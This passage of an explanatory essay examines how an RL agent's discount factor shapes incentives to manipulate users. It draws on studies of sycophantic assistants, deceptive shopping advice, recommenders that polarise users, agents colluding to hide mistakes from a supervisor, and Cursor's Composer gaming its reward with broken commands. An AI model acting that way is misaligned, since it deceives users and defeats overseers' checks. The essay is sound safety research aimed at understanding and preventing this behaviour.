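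Simulated users may also be easier to please than real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares models' conversations with people and with simulated users. The people were less sycophantic than the models, while the simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. This is a reason for caution about how often the behaviour would appear in practice, but it matters less for the targeting result, which holds as long as a small minority of real users reward bad advice.

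In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern when audiences made a single choice. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the models on the majority's choices. The trained models produced more misleading or otherwise harmful content than the untrained models in 18 of 20 comparisons. For example, the share of Qwen3-8B's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent under one training method.

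However, deception did not consistently rise with success. Disinformation in the other model's posts fell under both training methods, although the posts became more popular. Under one method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by more than half while its win rate hardly changed. In a test, real people preferred a trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56 per cent of 925 choices, so at least some of the gain in persuasiveness was real.

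Real users can also give higher ratings to conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or to lead the user to act against their own values. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harms received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The distortion may not have caused the higher ratings, since people who want to defer to an assistant may also rate it more generously. But a model trained on such ratings could learn to produce more of these conversations even if it considers only the current conversation.

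OpenAI had a related problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the updated model before its release had seemed to like it.

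In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That remedy lengthens the horizon, which would penalize flattery that users come to resent but could also reward the slow schemes that a low γ is meant to exclude.

Meta's developers used the same kind of signal more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers found that users often skipped the thumbs-up after an early clarifying question and gave it at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Models that predicted a thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions and rewarded sycophancy. The developers used these predictions only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement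 learning.

### Growing stakes

The earlier break-even calculations assumed a constant gain per step. If the gain grows at a rate g per step, a gain of b(1+g)ᵗ at step t has a present value of

γᵗ × b(1+g)ᵗ = b[γ(1+g)]ᵗ

When a scheme's gain grows by a fraction g each step, the agent values the scheme as if the gain were constant and the discount factor were γ(1+g). With γ = 0.9 and 10 per cent growth per step, this factor is 0.99, so the effective horizon is 100 steps instead of ten.

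In the earlier scheme, the agent gives up 1 unit of reward now and gains 0.2 per step from the tenth step onwards. At γ = 0.9, the gain has a present value of about 0.70, so the agent does better to decline. If the 0.2 grows by 10 per cent per step from today, the present value is about 18. Even if growth stops after 20 steps, the present value is still about 3.4. Unlimited growth divides the break-even discount factor by 1.1, which lowers it from about 0.92 to about 0.83. A lower γ can still remove the incentive for the scheme, but the designer has to lower it further.

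Investors value a share with steadily growing dividends in the same way. They divide next year's dividend by the discount rate minus the dividend's growth rate (r − g), so the value rises without limit as growth approaches the discount rate. At γ = 0.9, a gain from manipulation that grew by at least one-ninth (about 11.1 per cent) per step forever would have an infinite present value.

Growth could come from new users or from the agent's improving skills, but it matters only if it raises the extra reward from the scheme, not just the reward the agent would have earned anyway. Its effect also depends on the length of a step. If the gain doubles in a year and each step is a day, growth is only about 0.19 per cent per step, and a γ of 0.9 acts like 0.902. With monthly steps, the same growth makes it act like 0.95. The effect is therefore small for a chatbot whose steps are single replies, unless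 the gain grows very quickly.

### Penalties that come too late

A low γ shrinks later losses as well as later gains. Suppose a lie brings a reward of 1 now and a loss of 5 ten steps later, when people discover it. Its present value is 1 − 5γ¹⁰, which is negative only if γ is above (1/5)^(1/10), or about 0.85. The penalty therefore deters an agent with γ = 0.9, for which the lie is worth −0.74, but not one with γ = 0.8, for which it is worth +0.46.

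The table gives the loss needed to cancel an immediate gain of 1.

| Discount factor γ | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 | about 1.1 quadrillion |
| 0 | no loss is enough | no loss is enough | no loss is enough |

A designer may have to deal with both this lie and the version of the previous example's slow scheme without growth. The agent avoids the slow scheme if γ is below 0.916 and avoids the lie if γ is above 0.851, so it avoids both at any value in between. If people discover the lie only half the time, the expected loss is 2.5 and the lower limit rises to 0.912, which leaves only the values between 0.912 and 0.916. If they discover it 45 per cent of the time, the lower limit is 0.922 and no value of γ excludes both. Better detection would then be more useful than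 any change in the discount factor.

Another solution is to include later consequences in the current reward. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with language models that advised shoppers. They trained some models on ratings that a simulated shopper gave right after the conversation, and others on ratings given after the shopper had learned something about how the purchase turned out. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to shoppers fell below zero. One model trained on immediate ratings told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two sets had this resolution, when neither did.

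Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of model with 200 people in made-up shopping tasks. People who used a model trained on immediate ratings gave it 3.74 out of 5 at first, but only 2.65 once they learned whether their purchases met the requirements. A model trained on the later ratings scored 3.69 and 3.71. People regretted 64 per cent of their decisions with the first model and 23 per cent with the second. The later rating is still a single reward for the conversation, so this method can work even at γ = 0. But it relies on simulated outcomes, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

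### Honesty that depends on repeated dealings

A liar may also lose people's trust. The standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at every step whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates earns the temptation payoff T, where T > R > P. An assistant could cooperate by giving honest advice, and a user by relying on it.

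Suppose the user trusts the assistant until its first lie and never trusts it again. After that, the assistant earns P at every step. The two present values are

Stay honest: R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ)

Lie now: T + γP + γ²P + … = T + γP/(1−γ)

Honesty is at least as good if R ≥ (1−γ)T + γP, which rearranges to

γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 in his computer tournaments. With these values, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At γ = 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and a lie is worth 14. At γ = 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and a lie about 5.7. A designer who lowered γ from 0.9 to 0.4 to prevent slow manipulation would therefore remove the assistant's reason to be honest.

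The threshold is higher if users are slow to notice lies. If the assistant can lie for m steps before the user stops trusting it, the threshold becomes [(T−R)/(T−P)]^(1/m). With the same payoffs, this is 0.87 for five steps and 0.93 for ten. Forgiveness also raises the threshold. If the user withholds trust for only two steps, honesty requires a γ of at least 0.62. If the user withholds it for only one step, lying is better at every γ below 1.

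A high γ makes honesty possible in this game but does not guarantee it, because permanent distrust is also stable. If users never return, or cannot tell that an earlier answer was false, the prospect of future dealings gives the agent no reason to be honest at any γ. The same arithmetic applies to cooperation that a designer does not want. If two agents agree to hide each other's mistakes from a supervisor, but each would gain more today by reporting the other, a low γ makes their agreement harder to sustain.

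### Schemes with more than one break-even point

Some schemes are unattractive at both high and low values of γ but worthwhile in between. Suppose a shopping assistant gives up 1 in reward to set up a misleading offer, gains 5 at the next step from extra sales, and loses 6 at the step after that when customers leave. The present value of the scheme is

−1 + 5γ − 6γ² = −(1 − 2γ)(1 − 3γ)

The scheme's present value is positive only if γ is between 1/3 and 1/2. At γ = 0.9 it is −1.36, because the agent gives the final loss nearly full weight. At γ = 0.4 it is +0.04. At γ = 0.3 it is −0.04, because the gain has a present value of 1.5, while the initial loss of 1 and the discounted final loss of 0.54 total 1.54. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.4 therefore makes the scheme worthwhile, and lowering it further to 0.3 reverses that.

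The gain here is tiny because of the numbers chosen. With rewards of −1, +10 and −12, the scheme has a positive present value for any γ between about 0.12 and 0.72. Its present value is +1 at γ = 0.5, as large as the initial loss, and −1.72 at γ = 0.9.

In finance, such a project has more than one internal rate of return. A typical example is a mine, whose owner pays to open it, earns money from it, and later pays to clean up the site. The break-even factors of 1/2 and 1/3 correspond to internal rates of return of 100 and 200 per cent. Both are well above the discount rate of 11.1 per cent that matches γ = 0.9, so the usual rule of accepting a project whose internal rate of return exceeds the discount rate would wrongly accept this one. The reliable method is to calculate the present value at the γ the agent uses.

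By Descartes' rule of signs, a scheme can have at most as many break-even points as its rewards have changes of sign over time. In the previous section, each scheme's rewards changed sign once, from loss to gain, so each had a single break-even point. The lie with a delayed penalty also has one sign change, but from gain to loss, so it has positive present value below its break-even point rather than above it. The misleading offer has two sign changes, so it can have up to two break-even points.

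The earlier example from *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* works in the same way. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately. Another gives 0, then 6, then −8, so it is better only if γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. The paper also proves that the best action can switch any even number of times, at any chosen values of γ, even if the agent has only two policies. In one construction the switches occur at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An agent tested at γ = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would choose the same action each time, but at 0.7 or 0.3 it would choose the other one.

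The researchers chose the rewards in these examples to produce the switches, so the examples do not show how common the pattern is. By Blackwell's argument, the number of switches is still finite when there are finitely many states and actions.

Even this can fail if the agent is unsure how its environment behaves and plans for the worst case. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs a problem of this kind in which the better of two actions changes infinitely often as γ approaches 1. The endless switching occurs only near 1, so it matters more to designers of very patient agents than to those considering a low discount factor.

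## Recommender systems trained with short and long horizons

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or songs to show a user, and learns from what the user clicks. Designers can train it for the next click (γ = 0) or for clicks over many steps (γ near 1), and comparing the two directly tests the break-even arithmetic. If the arithmetic predicts manipulation well, a recommender trained for the next click should shift users' preferences less than one trained for the long run.

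### A comparison with simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison with simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real user's preferences. In the model, a user's preference and an item's content are both directions on a circle. The user's engagement with the item is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

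At each step the recommender offers a mix of items, and the user picks one, with items that match the user's current preference more likely to be chosen. Users expect future offers to resemble the latest one, so their preferences then drift towards ones that such offers would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like.

Some preferences lead to more engagement than others, because users who choose predictably pick well-matched items more often. Users choose most predictably when their preference is near 270°, and there is a smaller peak at 80°. They start at around 130° and, if the recommendations are random, mostly drift towards 80°. A recommender can get more engagement by moving them to 270°, but an item at 270° gives a user at 130° an engagement of only −0.77, so moving them means poor matches at first and better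 ones later.

Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on interactions of ten steps. The myopic policy had γ = 0 and the long-horizon policy γ = 0.99, at which the tenth reward still has 91 per cent of its weight. They then scored each policy's recommendations against three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at the time, which gives the engagement score; the user's initial preferences; and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which the paper calls natural preference shifts. The last two scores are "safe shift" measures. A low score on them suggests that the recommender has changed users' preferences in ways that would not otherwise have happened.

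Carroll and colleagues also trained a penalised version of each policy, with the equally weighted sum of all three scores as its reward. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated interactions.

| Policy | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
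| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long horizon raised engagement by 31 per cent, and users' preferences shifted much more. The items users ended up choosing were no better than unrelated content when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic policy (γ = 0) also shifted preferences in this direction, but much less strongly, as predicted.

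The penalised results complicate the case for a low discount factor. The penalised long-horizon policy has the highest sum partly because it was trained to maximise that sum. But the penalised myopic policy was trained on the same reward and scored considerably lower, 12.90 against 16.05. Keeping users close to their earlier preferences also requires actions whose benefits come later, and training with γ = 0 gives those benefits no weight. A short horizon was therefore an advantage only when the reward left out the shift in preferences. Engagement under the penalised long-horizon policy was only about 8 per cent lower than under the unpenalised myopic one.

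To use this penalty, a platform would have to estimate preferences from clicks. Carroll and colleagues tested this by training a neural network on 7,500 simulated interaction histories. A penalised long-horizon policy trained against the network's simulated users still scored 15.52 with the original simulated users. The network also ranked the policies correctly, but it overestimated the sum for the unpenalised long-horizon policy, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. An audit based on such a model could therefore understate the problem with unpenalised long-horizon policies.

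The choice of a safe baseline is also open to dispute. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender means random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all. Each would give a different natural shift, and some natural shifts might be towards more extreme views.

Carroll and colleagues built the environment so that a long-horizon policy would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they say that not all real settings will have this property. They deliberately included the profitable region at 270°, and users could neither decline an offer nor leave. The experiment is good evidence that a long horizon can produce manipulation that a short one mostly avoids, but it doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms. Because it used only two values of γ, it also doesn't show where the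 break-even point between them lies.

### Polarising users to win later clicks

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) studies a simulated political news feed. At each of 30 steps, the recommender shows a simulated user a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for a click. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. Showing a left-wing or right-wing user a post from the opposite side makes them more likely to click on later posts from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but they call their version greatly simplified.

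They used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, with γ = 0.999. The effective horizon is 1,000 steps, far longer than the 30-step episode, so there is almost no discounting. They chose a basic form of the algorithm that provably converges to the best policy, so that incomplete learning could not explain a harmless result.

The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the episode, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click. It did the opposite with right-wing users, and showed centrists what they already liked, since in this model it could not polarise them. The same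 phases appeared with users outside the training population.

The break-even formula explains the second phase. Suppose one right-wing post raises a strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40 to 44 per cent. Showing the post loses 0.3 expected clicks at that step, because the user clicks on it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4 for a left-wing post. It then adds 0.04 expected clicks at each later step. If the post is shown at the start of the episode, with 29 steps to follow, its present value is about +0.84 at γ = 0.999 and −0.26 at γ = 0.5, and it breaks even at a γ of about 0.89. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train a recommender with a low γ, so the claim that one would skip this phase is based only on this calculation.

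Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a crude alternative that made random recommendations for ten steps and then stuck to the source with the best click rate so far. The two earned similar total rewards. Polarising users therefore brought little extra reward, yet the algorithm learned that strategy each time they retrained it. The comparison is imperfect because some of the ten random posts would also have polarised users by chance.

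### Influence without an incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits its influence if the same training would have produced different recommendations had recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The three-phase strategy meets this definition, because without polarisation there would be no reason to show right-wing posts to left-wing users.

A recommender that always shows whatever the user is most likely to click on now generally does not meet the definition, because it would make the same choice whether or not the choice affected the user's later interests. Its choices can still change those interests. If someone with a mild interest in football sees football clips every day because they are most likely to click on those, the interest may grow and make them even more likely to click.

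Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled this process in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated user sees five of 100 items at each step. Interest in an item usually rises after a click and falls when the user ignores it, but for some items the reverse happens. The rate of change also differs between items. The researchers ran several recommenders for 5,000 steps and measured how far the user's interests moved from their starting point.

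One recommender, the "Oracle", knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five highest-ranked items, which is the best policy at γ = 0. Another, the "Optimal Oracle", chose the items whose appeal would grow fastest with exposure, which maximised long-term engagement. Interests moved fastest by far under the Optimal Oracle, then under the Oracle, then under two algorithms that explore less certain options, and slowest under random recommendations. This ranking agrees with the result of Carroll and colleagues, who modelled users quite differently. A short horizon slowed the shift but did not stop it, and under the Oracle the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to a handful of items.

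Removing the incentive to change the user therefore solves only part of the problem, whether through a low γ or through path-specific objectives, which exclude reward gained by changing the user. Jiang and colleagues found that the most effective remedies were continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items, which limits how often a user sees any one of them. A faster supply slowed the shift under every recommender, but both Oracles still pushed interests to extremes at every rate tested.

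Carroll and colleagues cite two more studies as evidence that myopic recommenders can influence users in undesirable ways, but both studies hold users' underlying preferences fixed. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, repeatedly retrained recommenders on the choices users had made from earlier recommendations. Users' choices became more alike than their preferences justified, with no matching gain in how much users benefited. With recommenders trained only once, the effect was mild and soon faded.

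Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, ran 20 rounds of recommendations on film ratings from 6,040 people. The mix of genres in users' profiles drifted from its starting point. The drift was greater for women, a minority in the data, whose profiles came to resemble those of the mostly male population. Mansoury and colleagues note that this was a change in the system's representation of users, not in their actual tastes. A distorted representation can lead to worse recommendations, but it is not manipulation.

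Even this kind of drift depends on the model. In the simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, recommendations became steadily more skewed towards popular films. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) found a clear initial bias towards popular items that shrank over repeated steps, even though the simulated users had no systematic preference that could explain the change.

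### What platforms optimise

Many commercial recommenders still have short horizons. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item and show the item with the highest chance. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues suggest that clickbait and angry posts may spread partly because of incentives within a single step, since such posts get clicks immediately. Platforms have had to demote them deliberately. Companies such as YouTube and Meta first became interested in longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, though Carroll and colleagues warn that slow manipulation would probably be harder to detect.

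Companies also have a commercial reason to train recommenders with longer horizons, because dissatisfied users may leave. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two categories of content. Users of the first type like category A with probability 0.95 and category B with probability 0.79, while users of the second type like them with probabilities 0.10 and 0.81. A myopic recommender that cannot tell the types apart always shows B, because the average user is more likely to like it. But if users leave after the first item they dislike, a user who likes each item with probability p will like p/(1−p) items on average before leaving. Users shown only category A will then like an average of 9.55 items, compared with about 4.0 for users shown only category B.

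With discounting, A becomes the better of the two policies once γ exceeds about 0.85. The paper proves that in other cases the myopic policy can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. The example also shows that a long horizon can have a side effect without changing anyone's mind. Nine in ten users of the second type leave after their first recommendation, so the recommender does better by keeping the users who are easiest to please.

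Some recent systems have lengthened the horizon. *RecoMind* (2025) describes growing interest in optimising satisfaction within and across sessions, where a session is one continuous period of use. Because it considers moving from existing systems to reinforcement learning costly and risky, it proposes a way to build on the models that companies already have. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a recommender on the discounted return over a session. Conventional models were slightly better at retrieving the items that users had engaged with, but the new model had the highest estimated long-term value. The estimates came from logged data and a model of user feedback, and a high estimate could reflect better service or successful influence on users.

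Spotify's horizon is much longer. *Impatient Bandits* describes the company's work on listening that develops over months. One model predicts whether a user will briefly engage with a recommended item, and another predicts how strong a listening habit the user will form with it. This design is meant to build habits, whereas a recommender that counts only the current session gets no reward for listening that happens next month. Building habits is not in itself manipulation, since many listeners may welcome help finding a podcast they will return to, but the same objective would also reward habits that listeners come to regret.

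There is much less evidence from real users than from simulations. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper cites experiments in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. But studies of polarisation have produced conflicting results. Among those that Jiang and colleagues review, one linked online services to both greater polarisation and more exposure to opposing views. Another found that people's own choices on Facebook contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. These studies did not compare short horizons with long ones.

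A direct test would assign users at random to recommenders with different values of γ and track their preferences for months. Only the platforms could easily run it, and they have little reason to publish a result that showed manipulation. Even then, γ would not fully describe a platform's horizon, because a company that trains for immediate clicks may still choose which version of its recommender to keep based on long-run profits.

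## Short-sighted learners that shape their own future inputs

A company may train several versions of a recommender for the next click and keep the one that performs best over a year. If one version happens to make its users easier to please, the company will probably keep it, even though its training didn't reward that change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this kind of selection can undo the effect of setting γ to 0.

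An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. For example, a news recommender may drive away moderate readers and so change its own audience. Snow also changes the data that reaches a crash-prediction model trained in summer, but the model did not cause the snow. A change in who uses a service is a covariate shift, and a change in what a given user clicks on is a concept shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) applies the same division to performative prediction, the wider study of predictions that alter what they predict. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), customers change their finances to get a better score from a credit model.

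Some of these shifts are desirable. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicts do not happen. A shift is a problem when a learner improves its score by changing people in ways the designer did not intend. For example, a recommender's predictions might improve only because hard-to-predict readers have left.

A learner with γ = 0 should have no reason to give up reward for such a shift, because its current action can change only later inputs, and later rewards have no weight in its objective. It can still change people by accident, as in the earlier football clips example. Krueger and colleagues looked for a stronger effect, in which learners gave up immediate reward and made their own future inputs more favourable.

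### Hidden and revealed incentives

In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner may fail to act on a revealed incentive, for example because the behaviour is too hard to discover.

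Setting γ to 0 hides an incentive, which Carroll and colleagues distinguish from removing it. The news service's accuracy would still rise if its unpredictable readers left, so any other process that responds to accuracy over time could be subject to the same incentive. To remove the incentive, a designer could restrict the system's ability to influence people or heavily penalise that influence.

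Good behaviour in a complicated environment is weak evidence that an incentive is hidden, because the learner may not have found the higher-reward strategy yet. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very small test problems, in which a learner that responded to the incentive would almost certainly act on it.

### A game against one's past self

The main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the agent's own previous action. Cooperating costs the agent 1/2 now and adds 1 to its reward at the next step. The payoffs are:

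| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives the agent 1/2 more reward at the current step than cooperating, whatever it did before. The present value of cooperating instead of defecting is −1/2 + γ, so the break-even discount factor is 0.5. An agent with γ = 0.9 should always cooperate, for an average reward of 0 per step. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, although its average reward is then −1/2 per step. Cooperation here represents an unwanted investment in future inputs, so the designer wants the agent to defect.

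The agent cannot observe its previous action, and its policy is one number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues first trained it at γ = 0 with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. It learned to defect, as intended. While the policy stays fixed, the agent's current choice is independent of its previous one, so any bonus from past cooperation raises the average reward of both actions equally, and defection keeps its advantage of 1/2.

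### Selection among many learners

They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks the learners by their latest reward and replaces the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Training each learner is the inner loop, and selecting among learners is the outer loop. Many learners now cooperated, even though the rewards were the same as before and γ was still 0.

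The payoffs explain why. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability p has an average reward of

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

The first term is the bonus from the learner's previous action, and the second is the penalty for its current one. The average rises with p, from −1/2 for a learner that always defects to 0 for one that always cooperates. Any single learner could raise its next reward by cooperating less, but learners that cooperate more have higher average scores, so selection tends to copy them.

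The outer loop favours cooperation, while REINFORCE moves each learner towards defection between selections. A shorter interval between selections gives REINFORCE less time to do this. Larger populations strengthen the outer loop's effect because they are more likely to contain extremely cooperative learners. Krueger and colleagues drew the starting policies at random and tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Under their distribution, the most cooperative of ten learners initially cooperates roughly 82 per cent of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 roughly 96 per cent.

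Extreme policies also change more slowly, because a learner that almost always cooperates rarely tries defection. The average REINFORCE update is proportional to p(1 − p), so at 96 per cent cooperation the average update towards defection is only about a seventh as strong as at 50 per cent. In the experiments, cooperation became common only when populations were large enough and intervals short enough.

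Cooperation appeared even with T = 1, when selection happens after every step and uses only the latest reward. That reward still depends on the previous action, and a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step earlier. Suppose one learner in a cooperative population switches to defection. It earns 1/2 once, so selection may copy it. At the next step it earns −1/2 while the cooperators earn 0, so it may be replaced.

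Another experiment separated this correlation from the effect of a longer horizon. The outer loop now used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last T steps, and cooperation appeared only when T was above 1. An outer loop that adds up several steps has its own horizon, whatever γ is in the inner loop. The learners do not need to reason about their later selves to cooperate, since selection keeps the policies that did well.

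### Cooperation without an outer loop

The correlation can mislead a single learner too. Krueger and colleagues trained an agent using Q-learning with γ = 0 and no selection. The agent estimates each action's value as the average reward it has received for that action. It chooses at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate.

Let a be the chance that the previous action was "cooperate" when the current one is "cooperate", and let b be the same chance when the current one is "defect". The payoffs give the two estimates:

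Cooperate: a × 0 + (1 − a) × (−1) = a − 1

Defect: b × 1/2 + (1 − b) × (−1/2) = b − 1/2

Cooperation looks better when a − 1 is greater than b − 1/2, which means that a − b exceeds 1/2.

Under a fixed policy, a equals b and defection looks better by 1/2. But the averages cover the agent's whole history, during which its policy may have changed. Suppose the agent preferred cooperation for one long stretch and defection for another equally long. If it chooses at random between the two actions 10 per cent of the time, it takes its preferred action 95 per cent of the time. Ignoring the step at which it switched, a is 0.905 and b is 0.095. The difference of 0.81 is larger than 1/2, so cooperation now looks better, with an estimate of about −0.10 against −0.41 for defection. This happens because the agent has credited its current cooperation with a bonus that came from its past cooperation.

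By the same calculation, cooperation looks better whenever the agent has preferred it for between about 6 and 94 per cent of its history. Above the upper limit, the agent switches to defection, soon receives several rewards of −1/2, and returns to cooperation. It should therefore cooperate at about 89 per cent of steps, with both estimates near −0.05. This is close to what Krueger and colleagues observed in the runs that stayed cooperative, where agents cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and both estimates were around −0.07.

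Cooperation persisted in 3 of the first 5 runs and in 10 of 30 overall, and it was still present in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But it required a favourable start, in which the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of a defection that had earned −1/2 and set its "previous action" to cooperation. Without this help, the agent always learned to defect. The error also depends on the agent being unable to observe its previous action. If it could, it could estimate each row of the payoff table separately, and defection is better in both rows. The experiment shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect this failure often.

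### A prediction task and a simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues found the same effect of selection in supervised learning, where a model learns to match known answers and has no discount factor. At each step the model predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all the randomness from the first number at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but makes the next prediction easier. Models almost never learned to do this under ordinary training, but often did under population-based training with large populations.

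A simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article brought the test closer to a real product. The recommender learned to predict which article a reader would click on, and put one article in the top position. Readers then became more interested in that article's topic, and types of reader who saw articles they liked visited more often. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders. In one condition, they also selected recommenders for accuracy every ten steps.

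Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and sped up the change in the audience, which typically narrowed to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. A recommender that predicts clicks better might shift its readers more anyway, so comparing recommenders at equal accuracy is more informative. In that comparison, selection was associated with smaller shifts than ordinary training below about 60 per cent accuracy and larger shifts above it, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit its influence.

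The 60 per cent threshold is specific to this simulation. Accuracy and shift affect each other, since a more uniform audience is easier to predict. The results held only when the types of reader were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than readers' interests. The researchers built both kinds of shift into the environment, so the simulation is evidence of how much selection adds to them, not of how common they are in real services.

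### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, a remedy that rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. In the game, a learner that cooperates in one copy gives up 1/2 in reward and moves on, and the next learner to arrive receives the bonus of 1. If a learner cooperates with probability p and the others cooperate with average probability m, its average reward becomes m − p/2 − 1/2. This falls as p rises, so selection now favours defection. The method needs more learners than there are steps between selections, so that no learner returns to a copy in time to benefit from its own cooperation.

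Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level in both small tests, and no Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time. The one partial exception was the test with ten learners and selection after every step, where up to 20 per cent of actions were still cooperative.

The method failed in the news simulation. It had no significant effect on the speed or size of the shifts when combined with population-based training, and it made learning worse when used alone. The researchers think the method does not suit this environment because the audiences in the different copies become different over time, so the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another. This is a serious limitation for real services, whose user groups also differ. The method also assumes that the copies do not affect each other, but users in different groups may talk to each other.

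### Retraining on users' reactions

A company's ordinary product cycle can also act as an outer loop. The company releases a model, collects users' reactions and uses them to produce the next version. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how short-sighted training can produce far-sighted systems, suggests that even engineers' adjustments to training settings are a weak form of outer loop, but leaves open whether those adjustments select strongly enough to matter.

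Some of these cycles are now as short as five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the developers of the coding tool Cursor train its model Composer on users' responses and can release an improved version that often. Composer exploited two flaws in the reward. On tasks it was likely to fail, it issued broken commands, which avoided a penalty because the developers were discarding those examples. It also asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Both behaviors avoided a penalty in the current interaction and did not depend on changing users, so they resemble the immediate manipulation that a low γ cannot prevent. The developers noticed both and changed the reward. They report no evidence that Composer shaped programmers' later habits, but they did not test for it.

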